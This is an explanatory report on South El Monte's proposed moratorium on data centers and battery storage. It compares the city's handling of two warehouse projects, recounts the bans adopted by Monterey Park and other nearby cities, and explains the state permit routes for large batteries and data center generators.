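The basic property tax rate is 1% of assessed value. If the building and its equipment were assessed at $500 million, the owner would pay about $5 million a year, but most of it would go to schools, the county and other agencies. A city that received a tenth of the tax would get $500,000. The tax on the servers would shrink as they lost value, until they were replaced.

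Madeline Ocampo was mostly right to expect no sales tax from a data center. Data centers sell space, power and computing, which California's sales tax generally doesn't cover. Baez may have been thinking of sales tax on the equipment. Servers are taxable, and the basic local share is 1%, or $1 million for every $100 million of servers. But that money often goes to the city where the seller is located, or into a pool shared by cities across the county. The city with the data center would have to make special arrangements to receive it.

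The developer's figure of $5 million a year is therefore possible, but only with a fairly high utility tax or regular purchases of new servers. That would be about $255 per resident, a lot for a small city. Without a utility tax, the reliable amount might be closer to $500,000, or $26 per resident. It isn't clear what South El Monte could charge, and a new utility tax would need voters' approval.

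A city can also negotiate payments directly. In 2024 Monterey Park began requiring a development agreement for data centers in the Saturn Park area, according to a transcript published by City Council Transcripts (2026). In such a contract, the developer can promise annual payments, a park or union wages in return for permission to build. City Attorney Karl Berger told Pugh that the project needed both a development agreement and a zoning change, and that the council was free to decide on each. A council with that discretion can ask for a guaranteed minimum payment instead of relying on a forecast.

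Developers may be willing to pay because suitable sites are scarce. Bisnow reported that only a handful of new data centers were in development around Los Angeles, in places with favorable electricity conditions. But the city has to require an agreement before anyone applies under looser rules. Monterey Park's code treated a "data processing facility" differently from a data center, and staff could have approved one without a council vote.

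The value of the deal also depends on what else the land could be used for. Pugh complained of "chronic vacancy" in Saturn Park, and the building there had stood mostly unused for years, so Monterey Park was giving up little by replacing it. South El Monte's vacant site had other possible uses, such as a warehouse or housing. A data center that paid the city $500,000 a year would be a poor use of one of its few large sites, but a data center would be worth considering if it guaranteed $5 million, used clean generators and stood well away from homes.

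## How ordinary planning review handled two warehouses in South El Monte

South El Monte's council used ordinary planning review to reject the Lexington-Gallatin warehouse. The same process allowed another large warehouse on Rosemead Boulevard, next to a mobile home park, largely because the zoning there already permitted warehouses. A data center or battery facility on the Lexington-Gallatin land would almost certainly have needed the council's approval too, but a small facility of either kind in an industrial zone might have gotten a permit without a public hearing.

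### When a city can refuse a project

Under by-right approval, also called ministerial approval, staff must approve a project that meets written standards, such as those for permitted uses, height and parking. Discretionary approval lets officials decide whether a project suits the site, so they can refuse it or attach conditions.

CEQA applies only to discretionary approvals, so a by-right project can get a building permit without an environmental study or a hearing. Neighbors may first learn of it when construction starts.

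A discretionary project usually goes through these steps:

1. The developer applies, and city staff check that the application is complete.
2. Staff or consultants study the likely environmental effects. If the developer can reduce every serious effect to an acceptable level, the city prepares a fairly short document called a mitigated negative declaration. If a serious effect might remain, the city must prepare an environmental impact report (EIR), which is longer and compares alternatives.
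3. The public comments on the draft, typically for 30 days on a mitigated negative declaration and 45 days on an EIR.
4. The planning commission holds a hearing. It can decide on many permits itself, but only the council can change the zoning or the general plan, which sets out what kinds of development belong where.
5. Opponents of a commission decision can usually appeal to the council, and after that they can sue.

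A council has more freedom to refuse a zoning change than a conditional use permit. Changing the zoning is a form of lawmaking, and a council can decline to do it for almost any rational reason. When a project needs only a conditional use permit, the zoning already allows that kind of use in principle, so the city must justify a refusal with evidence about the particular project. A general feeling that the city has enough warehouses would be reason enough to refuse a zoning change, but probably not a conditional use permit.

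### 825 Lexington-Gallatin Road

The Lexington-Gallatin land is at the city's southwestern edge, across the road from single-family houses. It was zoned Commercial, which does not permit warehouses, according to the City of South El Monte's *Notice of Preparation (NOP) of a Draft Environmental Report* (2024). So Magellan Value Partners needed the council to change both the zoning and the general plan. The City of South El Monte's *Notice of Availability (NOA) of a Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2025) lists several other approvals, including a conditional use permit and a development agreement. The file numbers for the zoning and general plan changes begin with 23, so Magellan probably applied in 2023.

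The building's floor area would have been about half the area of its lot, just within the general plan's limit for commercial sites. A developer could propose a shopping center of the same size without asking the council to change the plan.

The site is in the area that can flood behind Whittier Narrows Dam, and the US Army Corps of Engineers has an easement to let floodwater cover it. Construction there may not reduce the reservoir's capacity. Magellan proposed to dig out the northwestern half of the site and use the soil to raise the other half for the warehouse. The lowest part of the resulting basin would have been about 15 feet below the warehouse floor. The project also needed the Corps' permission.

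The land that Magellan offered the city for a park was the half it planned to dig out as a basin. At the July 21 council meeting, Greg Viegas and Peter Gonzalez said the developer was giving the land away to avoid liability for floods, according to GatherGov. The documents don't show Magellan's motives, but they make the suspicion reasonable, since the company could not have built in the basin anyway. The city would also have had to build the park itself. The offer still had some value, because soccer fields are a sensible use for land that rarely floods and South El Monte has few places for a 10.7-acre park.

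The City of South El Monte's *Summary Form for Electronic Document Submittal* puts the project's greenhouse gas emissions at about 7,977 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, slightly more than the figure in the residents' petition. About 1,700 cars emit that much in a year. The estimate already accounted for nine measures to reduce emissions, and the city said it could do little more because it had limited control over vehicles, especially outside its borders.

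Greenhouse gas emissions were the only serious effect that the city expected to remain, which is a strange result for the people living across the road, because the gases harm them no more than anyone else. The neighbors objected to diesel trucks and traffic, but the city did not list air quality or transportation among the potentially significant effects. It concluded that mitigation would sufficiently reduce noise and flooding. These findings may be correct under the legal thresholds, but a project that meets them can still be unpleasant to live beside.

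A city council can approve a project despite an unavoidable effect by adopting a "statement of overriding considerations", which explains why the benefits outweigh the harm. Such a statement was on the agenda for a public hearing on May 5, 2026, according to the city's notice on NoticeRegistry. The council could therefore have approved the warehouse that night, along with all the changes Magellan needed.

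The petitioners' complaint about poor notice is hard to check. The city held a public meeting in July 2024 on what the EIR should cover, and anyone who needed a translator had to ask a week in advance. The city accepted comments on the draft from August 28 to October 13, 2025, and published a newspaper notice 15 days before the May hearing. None of this shows whether people on the four nearby streets received a letter.

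At the July 21 meeting, Carmen Piña said the city had not properly notified schools and accused the city attorney of failing to explain the project's hazards to the council. Notice also matters in court because, according to the May hearing notice, anyone who sued might be limited to issues that somebody had raised at the hearing or in writing beforehand.

In an October 8 article, Greenspon wrote that the warehouse had been "recently rejected". No news report or city document appears to give the date, the vote or the council's reasons. Residents were still urging the council to reject the project on July 21, so the council probably voted that night or later. By then, more than two years had passed since the city announced the EIR.

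The council may have had environmental reasons, preferred shops on the site, or feared the recall that Viegas had mentioned. The reason hardly matters for a zoning change, because the council had no duty to rezone the land and Magellan would have had a hard time forcing it to.

### 2222 Rosemead Boulevard

The warehouse on Rosemead Boulevard was easier to approve. An auto body shop and a steel drum reconditioning company had previously used the 5.14-acre site, and their buildings were demolished by early 2022. The site was zoned Commercial Manufacturing, which permits warehouses, according to the City of South El Monte's *2222 Rosemead Boulevard Warehouse Development* (2024). The project needed a conditional use permit only because its building was larger than 20,000 square feet; it was nearly eight times that size.

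The city prepared a mitigated negative declaration, concluding that the developer could reduce every significant effect, including noise and hazardous materials, to an acceptable level, and opened it to comment for 30 days. The developer did not yet know who would use the building and proposed to let it operate around the clock, but trucks could not move around the site or load between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. That restriction would matter to people in the mobile home park to the south, and critics of the moratorium expected ordinary review to provide this kind of protection.

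The planning commission approved the warehouse by November 21, 2024. Someone appealed, and the council denied the appeal after a hearing on April 15, 2025, according to the City of South El Monte's *2222 Rosemead Boulevard Warehouse Development* (2025). The grounds for the appeal do not seem to be public.

| | Lexington-Gallatin Road | Rosemead Boulevard |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 21.17 acres | 5.14 acres |
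| Building | 221,815 sq ft | 156,877 sq ft |
| Loading docks | 27 | 13 |
| Zoning | Commercial | Commercial Manufacturing |
| Were warehouses a permitted use? | No | Yes, with a conditional use permit above 20,000 sq ft |
| Environmental document | EIR | Mitigated negative declaration |
| Time from first environmental notice to final decision | More than two years | About six months |
| Result | Rejected | Approved |

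Both sites were near homes, and the approved warehouse covered more of its lot than the other. The clearest difference between the sites was their zoning. The council could stop the Lexington-Gallatin Road warehouse by leaving the law unchanged, but to stop the one on Rosemead Boulevard, it would have had to explain what was wrong with that particular building.

The greenhouse gas findings are harder to reconcile. The Rosemead Boulevard warehouse would emit about 5,600 metric tons a year if emissions were proportional to floor area, or about 3,800 if they were proportional to the number of loading docks. Both numbers are above the 3,000-ton threshold the city used for the other warehouse, yet the city found that the Rosemead Boulevard warehouse's emissions would not be significant, even without mitigation. The two studies may have made different assumptions about trucks or used different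 thresholds. The regional air district's threshold is 10,000 tons for industrial projects that it reviews itself.

The choice matters because a significant effect that the developer couldn't reduce would have required a full EIR. Kimley-Horn worked on both studies, as the State Clearinghouse's *Notice of Completion & Environmental Document Transmittal* shows for Lexington-Gallatin. Its finding there was inconvenient for Magellan, so there is little reason to think the consultants were simply helping developers.

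### Why residents wanted no new warehouses

By the October meeting, residents had seen several large warehouses proposed within a few years. Citizen Portal's *Council asks for quarterly reports on commercial development as projects advance* (2025), an AI-written summary of a July 2025 council meeting, mentions a third warehouse, of 103,000 square feet, at 11214 Rush. The three total about 480,000 square feet, or 11 acres, of floor space in a city of less than three square miles.

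Trucks are the most obvious reason to object to the total number of warehouses rather than to any one of them. When each warehouse is studied separately, its trucks can appear to add only a little to existing traffic. CEQA requires cities to consider the cumulative effects, but residents may still feel that nobody counts all the trucks. The regional air district treats large warehouses as a source of pollution. Its Rule 2305 requires operators of warehouses of at least 100,000 square feet to reduce truck emissions, for example by using cleaner trucks, or pay a fee.

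The city also has a history of industrial pollution. Gonzalez cited groundwater contamination that he attributed to Cardinal Industries, and city staff told the council in July 2025 that they were tracking soil cleanup on several parcels. People who have lived with this pollution have some reason to doubt assurances about the next project, although a modern warehouse is much cleaner than a plant that reconditions steel drums.

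Residents also worried about losing the land. A warehouse can occupy a site for decades, and South El Monte has few big sites left for the housing, sports fields or shops that speakers preferred. Balam Corzantez's idea of local businesses was probably the easiest to carry out on Lexington-Gallatin Road because it fit the existing zoning.

Shops could help the city's budget too. Council member Manuel Acosta asked for regular reports on development, partly to support sales tax revenue while the budget was under pressure. A warehouse that only stores and ships goods usually brings in little sales tax, while a restaurant or store collects it every day. The Rosemead Boulevard building includes 7,879 square feet of retail space, only 5% of the total.

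Some Spanish-speaking people who addressed the council about the Lexington-Gallatin project seem to have supported it, since Viegas said he suspected they had been coerced. GatherGov's summary contains no evidence of coercion, and they may simply have wanted a job for a relative or a park for their children.

Ordinary review could not have given the residents what they asked for, because warehouses are a permitted use in both the Commercial Manufacturing and Manufacturing zones. To prevent more of them, the council would have to change the zoning code. It could ban new warehouses, or require a conditional use permit for smaller buildings and a minimum distance from homes. The second option would probably address most of the complaints about trucks while still allowing warehouses for local businesses that need to store stock.

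### Whether a data center or battery facility could have avoided review

Before October 2026, the answer depended on the zone, and on how city staff classified a use that the code may not have mentioned.

South El Monte had rewritten its zoning code two years earlier. The City of South El Monte's *South El Monte Comprehensive Zoning Update* (2024) describes an effort to speed up housing construction and condense the code from 52 chapters to 16. It lists a new ministerial process for some affordable housing, but no changes for data centers or battery storage. The city could still have carried over an older list of permitted uses that included either one. Section 17.09.020 of the city's code lists the permitted manufacturing uses, and without that list it is unclear what staff would have had to approve.

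Residents worried most about the Lexington-Gallatin site, where the existing rules also protected them best. The site is commercial land, which the general plan reserves for shops, offices and services. A building full of servers and generators doesn't fit those uses well, and a field of batteries fits them even less, though a developer might argue that a data center is a kind of office or service. Magellan would most likely have had to ask for new zoning again, from a council that had just turned it down. Any large project would also have to preserve the flood storage.

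**Industrial land.** A data center would have had a better chance here because it looks much like a warehouse from outside, with few windows, and has even fewer workers. Monterey Park had this kind of gap in its rules, which were looser for a "data processing facility." In South El Monte's Commercial Manufacturing zone, a building of more than 20,000 square feet would still have needed a conditional use permit. At the Monterey Park project's density, a data center just under that size would draw about 4 MW, less than a tenth of that project's power but still enough to need backup generators.

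The rules for the Manufacturing zone are less clear. Warehouses are a permitted use there, but the Lexington-Gallatin project needed a conditional use permit even though Magellan was asking for Manufacturing zoning. If the permit was required because of the building's size, a large data center would probably have needed one too. If it was required for something else, such as the digital billboard Magellan also proposed, the zone might have allowed much bigger projects without one.

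A limit on building size might not apply to a row of outdoor battery containers, since the containers may not count as a building. But staff would have had difficulty classifying the facility as a warehouse, because warehouses store goods, not electricity. They would more likely have treated it as a utility or as a use the code didn't allow. Covina and Irwindale both put their large battery projects through discretionary review, and South El Monte would probably have done the same.

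The critics were therefore mostly right that the city could already refuse a large project. Ralph Velador's claim that a city can stop a project "at any moment" was accurate for the Lexington-Gallatin warehouse. It was less accurate for Rosemead Boulevard, where the council would have needed evidence to support a refusal, and it would be false for any project allowed by right. The city's existing power to refuse also weakens its legal case for an urgency moratorium, since approval could hardly be imminent on a site that needed new zoning.

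Under ordinary review, residents have to defeat each unwanted project separately. They spent months campaigning against one warehouse, and a different council could decide the next application. Developers can lose time too. Magellan went through at least two years of studies and hearings before it got a refusal. With a clear prohibition, it would have known much sooner to look elsewhere.

The city could fix the main weakness without a total ban by naming data centers and battery storage in its zoning code and requiring the council's approval for each project. This might have satisfied Frankie Jimenez, who said he would accept more standards written through the normal process. Residents who didn't trust a future council would still have preferred a ban.

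## What moratoriums in nearby cities led to, and what a city ban cannot stop

Monterey Park went from a 45-day moratorium to a ban that only voters can repeal in less than five months. Alhambra and Coachella also banned data centers in 2026, while Montebello's moratorium seems to have simply expired. A ban would let South El Monte block data centers within its borders, but neighboring cities could still approve them, and the developer of a large battery facility could ask the state for a permit instead.

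### How Monterey Park got to a ban

Opposition to the Saturn Street data center began late and by chance, in November 2025, when someone in a group chat about immigration enforcement asked whether anyone had heard of a data center proposal in Monterey Park. Hrag Balian and his wife, Emily Chu, then read more than a thousand pages of documents about the proposal. They attended a public hearing and found the chambers empty, according to *The ripple effects of organizing against data centers* (2026). The couple then started a campaign with the activist group San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action.

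Monterey Park's notice rules help explain why the room was empty. The city notifies only property owners within 300 feet of a proposed development, according to L.A. TACO's *SGV Organizers Step Up to Stop Data Centers* (2026). Steven Kung, the screenwriter who later criticized the building trades at the April hearing, lived about 500 feet from the site.

The campaign filled the council chambers on January 21, 2026. Nearly 80 residents had spoken by the meeting's fifth hour, LAist reported, and two council members said they would consider a permanent ban. The council unanimously adopted a 45-day moratorium. According to City of Monterey Park's *City Council Adopts Data Center Moratorium* (2026), it would stay in place while staff prepared rules to "prohibit data centers throughout Monterey Park".

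On March 4, the council voted unanimously to put a ban on the June ballot, extend the moratorium to January 21, 2027, have staff draft a separate ban that the council could adopt itself, and authorize the city attorney to defend these decisions in court, according to the City of Monterey Park's *Monterey Park City Council Places Data Center Prohibition on June 2 Ballot* (2026) and LAist's *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers*.

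Bryan Marsh, an executive at the developer HMC StratCap, told the council that night that his company had bought the land in December 2024 after the city gave assurances that a data center was viable there. He asked the city to help find "alternative land uses" for the property. City Attorney Karl Berger said the project did not appear to be vested, meaning the company had not secured a right to build under the old rules. The company had an application on file but no hearing date.

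The developer withdrew the application that month, before the city had adopted either ban. The campaign and the moratorium had been enough to end the project, and the bans were meant to prevent future ones.

On April 20, Monterey Park's council adopted its own ban, which also declared data centers a public nuisance, according to *California Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory. On June 2, voters approved Measure NDC, which amended the city's general plan. Under the wording of the city's ballot question, the ban continues "until ended by voters". A later council can therefore repeal the April ordinance but not the measure.

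Measure NDC had about 86% support in the early count (The Real Deal, *Data center developers ousted from Monterey Park as voters approve permanent ban*, 2026). The official results were 88.3% in favor, 10,321 votes to 1,362 (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*, 2026).

That result weakens Jason Baez's argument in April that the opponents at the hearing were only 0.17% of the city's population. The yes votes equaled about 17% of the population.

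### What happened in other cities

*California Moratoria* listed only four data center moratoriums in the state in April 2026, and three were in cities close to South El Monte (Monterey Park, Montebello and El Monte). The Los Angeles Times (2026) also reported one in Baldwin Park. The table adds two cities that banned data centers and two that dealt with battery storage.

| City | Use | First action | Project pending? | Extension | Outcome |
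|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montebello | Data centers | Moratorium, February 12, 2026 | No | None found by late April | Apparently lapsed; staff told to write standards |
| El Monte | Data centers | Moratorium, March 18, 2026 | None identified | On the agenda for April 22 | Unclear |
| Alhambra | Data centers | Zoning ban by June 2026 | None known | Not needed | Ban, confirmed by voters |
| Coachella | Data centers | Moratorium proposed in June 2026 | Yes, but no complete application | Not needed for a ban | Permanent ban, August 26, 2026 |
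| Covina | Batteries | Planning commission refusal, June 2026 | Yes, 110 MW | No moratorium known | Council vote due in July; result unclear |
| Escondido | Commercial batteries | Moratorium, October 2024 | Yes, 50 MW | Twice | Two-year limit reached in October 2026; result unclear |

Montebello is probably the closest match to South El Monte. It had no project of its own, but its council was responding to one in Monterey Park, about half a mile away. The council voted 5–0 for a moratorium and asked staff to study the effects, coordinate with neighboring cities and propose zoning standards. The 45 days ran out around March 29, and a month later *California Moratoria* reported finding no extension or replacement. A lapse would have done little immediate harm because no developer was waiting, but it would suggest that a city can easily lose interest after adopting a moratorium.

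El Monte, South El Monte's northern neighbor, had no identified project either. Its April 22 council agenda included a proposal to extend its moratorium by 10 months and 15 days. If the council passed the extension, the moratorium should last until March 2027.

Alhambra's council skipped the usual moratorium. It defined data centers and then prohibited them in office and industrial zones, according to LAist's *Alhambra adds measure seeking to ban data centers to November ballot* (2026). In July it voted 5–0 to ask voters for a citywide ban. Los Angeles County's *Measures Appearing on the Ballot* (2026) lists this as Measure DB, which needed a simple majority. The ordinance exempts data facilities that only support another main use on the same site, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alhambra and Emporia Put Data Center Bans on the November 3 Ballot* (2026).

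The measure almost certainly passed. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reported that voters supported limits in 40 of 41 local contests across the country on November 3. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. One of the five full bans that passed was in California.

Coachella's council voted unanimously for a permanent data center ban that would take effect after 30 days, according to MyNewsLA's *Coachella Council Votes to Permanently Ban Data Centers* (2026). It used the ordinary procedure, which does not require an emergency.

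A 45-day pause doesn't automatically become a ban. Monterey Park and Coachella were each fighting a developer, and Alhambra is next to Monterey Park. Montebello and El Monte, the two cities with no project, planned to study the subject. South El Monte is more like Montebello and El Monte, although its residents were already asking for a ban on the night of the first vote.

A South El Monte council member could also reasonably conclude that a ban is politically safer than a pause. Vinh Ngo requested Monterey Park's January moratorium, but Kung still ran against him in November, arguing that the city had failed to do its research. Ngo's campaign mailers presented him as the candidate who had kept data centers out. In Alhambra, both candidates in one council district advertised their opposition to data centers.

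Voters have also supported partial bans. Bonatesta counted twelve on November 3, more than twice the number of full bans. In Grove City, Ohio, voters required public approval of any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A similar rule in South El Monte would have given residents a veto over a project like Monterey Park's while leaving small data centers to ordinary review. It might satisfy people who don't trust the council but don't object to a small data center.

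Oakley, a city east of San Francisco, chose to write standards for data centers. It removed them from the permitted uses of an industrial project before approving the project, then adopted a moratorium in April because its code did not define or regulate them. Staff and the planning commission were to draft the rules.

Lawsuits have been less common than threats. HMC StratCap threatened to sue Monterey Park but withdrew its application, and no suit seems to have followed. Imperial County was sued and lost, but a developer there had a large project close to approval. Most of the cities in the table had nobody with as much reason to sue.

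### The City of Industry

A ban in South El Monte would have no effect in the City of Industry, which lies to the east and is almost entirely warehouses, factories and shops. L.A. TACO has reported on three possible data center sites there: the Puente Hills Mall, the former Madrid Middle School and a warehouse owned by Majestic Realty.

The mall has drawn the most attention. Residents of nearby communities discovered in mid-December 2025 that the city planned a data center there, and they said officials had told them very little about it, according to CALO News. Kung described the battery storage the city has approved there as a way "to power this data center", according to ABC7's *Monterey Park voters approve Measure NDC* (2026). The batteries would more likely serve as a backup supply.

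The people who live around the mall have little say because most of them can't vote in the City of Industry. The 2020 census counted fewer than 300 residents in the city, so very few voters choose the council that controls the city's land. LAist's *San Gabriel Valley residents fighting data centers hit a 12-mile-long snag* (2026) calls the city "seemingly unaccountable to surrounding residents".

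Many of those residents live in unincorporated communities such as Rowland Heights and Bassett, which have no city council. The county's Board of Supervisors governs them, but it doesn't decide zoning inside the City of Industry. School boards are the highest offices that these communities elect entirely by themselves. Three opponents of data centers ran for school board seats there in November. A school board can publicly object to a data center, but it can't deny it a permit.

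Outsiders can still comment on a project's environmental study or sue over it, unless the city's zoning allows the project by right. Comments and lawsuits can make a project cleaner or delay it, but they don't let the neighbors decide whether it gets built.

The mall is about eight miles from South El Monte, too far for noise or a battery evacuation to reach the city. A data center at the city's western end would be much closer.

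### Whether projects really move farther away

Frankie Jimenez told South El Monte's council that developers would build rejected projects farther away. ABC7's report on Measure NDC ended with a similar prediction, that data centers would "plug into someone else's community." Neither prediction came with an example of a project that had moved.

To show that a ban displaced a project, someone would have to follow the developer from the city that refused the project to a replacement site. Greenspon linked Jimenez's words to a CalMatters article about the Moss Landing battery fire, but Vistra built those batteries years before any of these bans. Residents learned of the City of Industry's plans about a month before Monterey Park adopted its first moratorium, so the moratorium can't have caused those plans.

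The idea is still plausible, because companies still need computing power after Monterey Park's vote. How far a project moves probably depends on its purpose. An operator can train AI models almost anywhere with enough electricity, and might choose another state. ArcaMax quotes Paryavi, an industry figure who expects investors to avoid California because of its rules. A data center that rents space to Los Angeles businesses has more reason to stay in the region, because those customers want short connections and easy access to their servers.

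Some distant places have also turned against data centers. In April 2026, Imperial County's supervisors approved combining several tracts of land for a huge data center, then declared a moratorium in June after months of backlash, according to Piedmont Exedra. Coachella, also in the desert, permanently banned data centers after a 240-acre campus was proposed there. Western City's *Cities are caught in the middle of a data center backlash* reported that a developer withdrew a proposal in El Segundo, on the coast, during a planning commission meeting. Each refusal leaves developers fewer places to build, so some projects may be smaller, delayed or canceled.

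Jimenez's concern about commuting therefore depends on where the work goes. A data center in the City of Industry would hardly lengthen his drive from Norwalk, but one in Arizona would be too far for him to commute. Construction workers would lose very little work from a ban in South El Monte alone, since nobody had proposed a project there. They could lose substantially more if most cities in the region adopted bans.

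### The state permit for large batteries

A city ban is less effective against battery storage than against data centers, because AB 205, a 2022 state law, lets developers of large storage facilities apply to the California Energy Commission instead of the city. Facilities qualify if they can store at least 200 MWh, enough to supply 50 MW for four hours.

The process is optional for the developer. It works roughly like this:

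1. The developer files an application, and commission staff check that it is complete.
2. The commission holds a public meeting in the area and consults the city, which can object or ask for conditions.
3. Staff prepare an environmental impact report and take public comments.
4. The commissioners vote, normally within 270 days of receiving a complete application.

A permit from the commission replaces the city's. To approve a project that conflicts with a local law, such as a ban, the commissioners must find that public convenience and necessity require it and that no better feasible way exists to achieve the same result. They must also find that the project would benefit the local government economically. The developer has to sign a binding agreement with at least one community organization and meet state standards for wages and trained workers, which should make this route attractive to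 construction unions.

The commission approved the first project under this law in June 2025. The Darden Clean Energy Project, on farmland in Fresno County, combines 1,150 MW of solar panels with up to 4,600 MWh of batteries. Approval isn't automatic. Earlier that year, commission staff recommended rejecting a wind farm in Shasta County, which had refused the project and then banned large wind farms. A battery project in South El Monte could face a similar recommendation, because the commission might not consider a crowded city the only feasible place for it.

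A developer wouldn't need much land to qualify for a state permit. At the densities proposed in Covina and approved in Irwindale, the 50 MW minimum would take up about one and a half to two acres. The South El Monte lot where Magellan wanted to build a warehouse could hold five to seven times that capacity. Even with a state permit, a developer would still need the Army Corps of Engineers' permission to build there.

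Under the law, a city that bans all battery storage would be least able to block the large facilities that could force thousands of people to evacuate, and most able to block small ones, which pose little danger. AB 303, the failed bill that would have kept large batteries away from homes, would also have removed them from the state permit process.

South El Monte could prepare for this by adopting specific safety rules on spacing, battery chemistry and emergency plans. The commissioners could still override these rules, but they might find it easier to include reasonable ones as conditions than to work around a total ban.

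A city ban may also not cover batteries built by utilities or public water agencies. City zoning generally doesn't apply to facilities that Southern California Edison builds for itself, which the California Public Utilities Commission oversees. State law exempts many water facilities built by public agencies from local zoning. The battery that burned in La Verne belonged to a water agency, so a city ban there might not have prevented the fire.

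### Data centers and the 50 MW line

Data centers don't qualify for the optional state permit. But the Energy Commission has authority over fuel-burning power plants of 50 MW or more, and it applies that authority to the backup generators at large data centers. A developer whose generators would serve between 50 and 100 MW can ask for a small power plant exemption. If the commission grants it, the local government still decides whether to allow the data center.

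State review of data centers therefore adds work but leaves the decision with the city. Paryavi complained about this rule, noting that the largest data centers now need 20 times as much power. The rule may also explain why Monterey Park's project had a planned maximum of 49.999 MW.

### Other limits from the state and Washington

State lawmakers could override city bans on data centers, as they have overridden some local restrictions on housing. But two of the bills before them in April 2026, SB 978 and SB 1168, would have put new burdens on data centers without forcing any city to accept one.

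The federal government has mainly tried to make its own approvals faster. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for large data centers and make federal land available for them. A city's zoning does not depend on those permits. His December 2025 order called for federal legislation to override some state AI laws, but told officials not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

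Congress could still pass a law that limits local bans, and the industry has reason to ask for one after losing so many public votes. Voter approval would give a city's ban no extra protection against such a law.

### What residents would gain from a ban

A ban would most benefit South El Monte residents who live near land that could attract a data center. They would not have to worry about generators running across the street during a blackout or fans humming at night. They could also stop checking every planning notice for a data center application. For someone who spent months fighting the Lexington-Gallatin warehouse, not having to keep watch may matter as much as the protection from noise.

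A city ban applies only within the city limits. A circle with South El Monte's area would have a radius of a little under a mile, so practically everyone lives within a mile of land that another government controls. The 2024 evacuation in Escondido reached roughly half a mile from the fire, so a fire at a battery facility just outside South El Monte could force people inside the city to evacuate. Residents might gain more from a permanent ban on large batteries in El Monte than from a second ordinance in their own city.

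A local ban would make almost no difference to electricity bills, because Edison's customers share most costs wherever a data center is built. It would also do little about climate change or the region's power demand if developers built elsewhere in the state.

A ban on data centers and battery storage facilities would also leave developers free to propose warehouses in South El Monte's industrial zones. Warehouses are the more likely nuisance for many of the residents who spoke in October.
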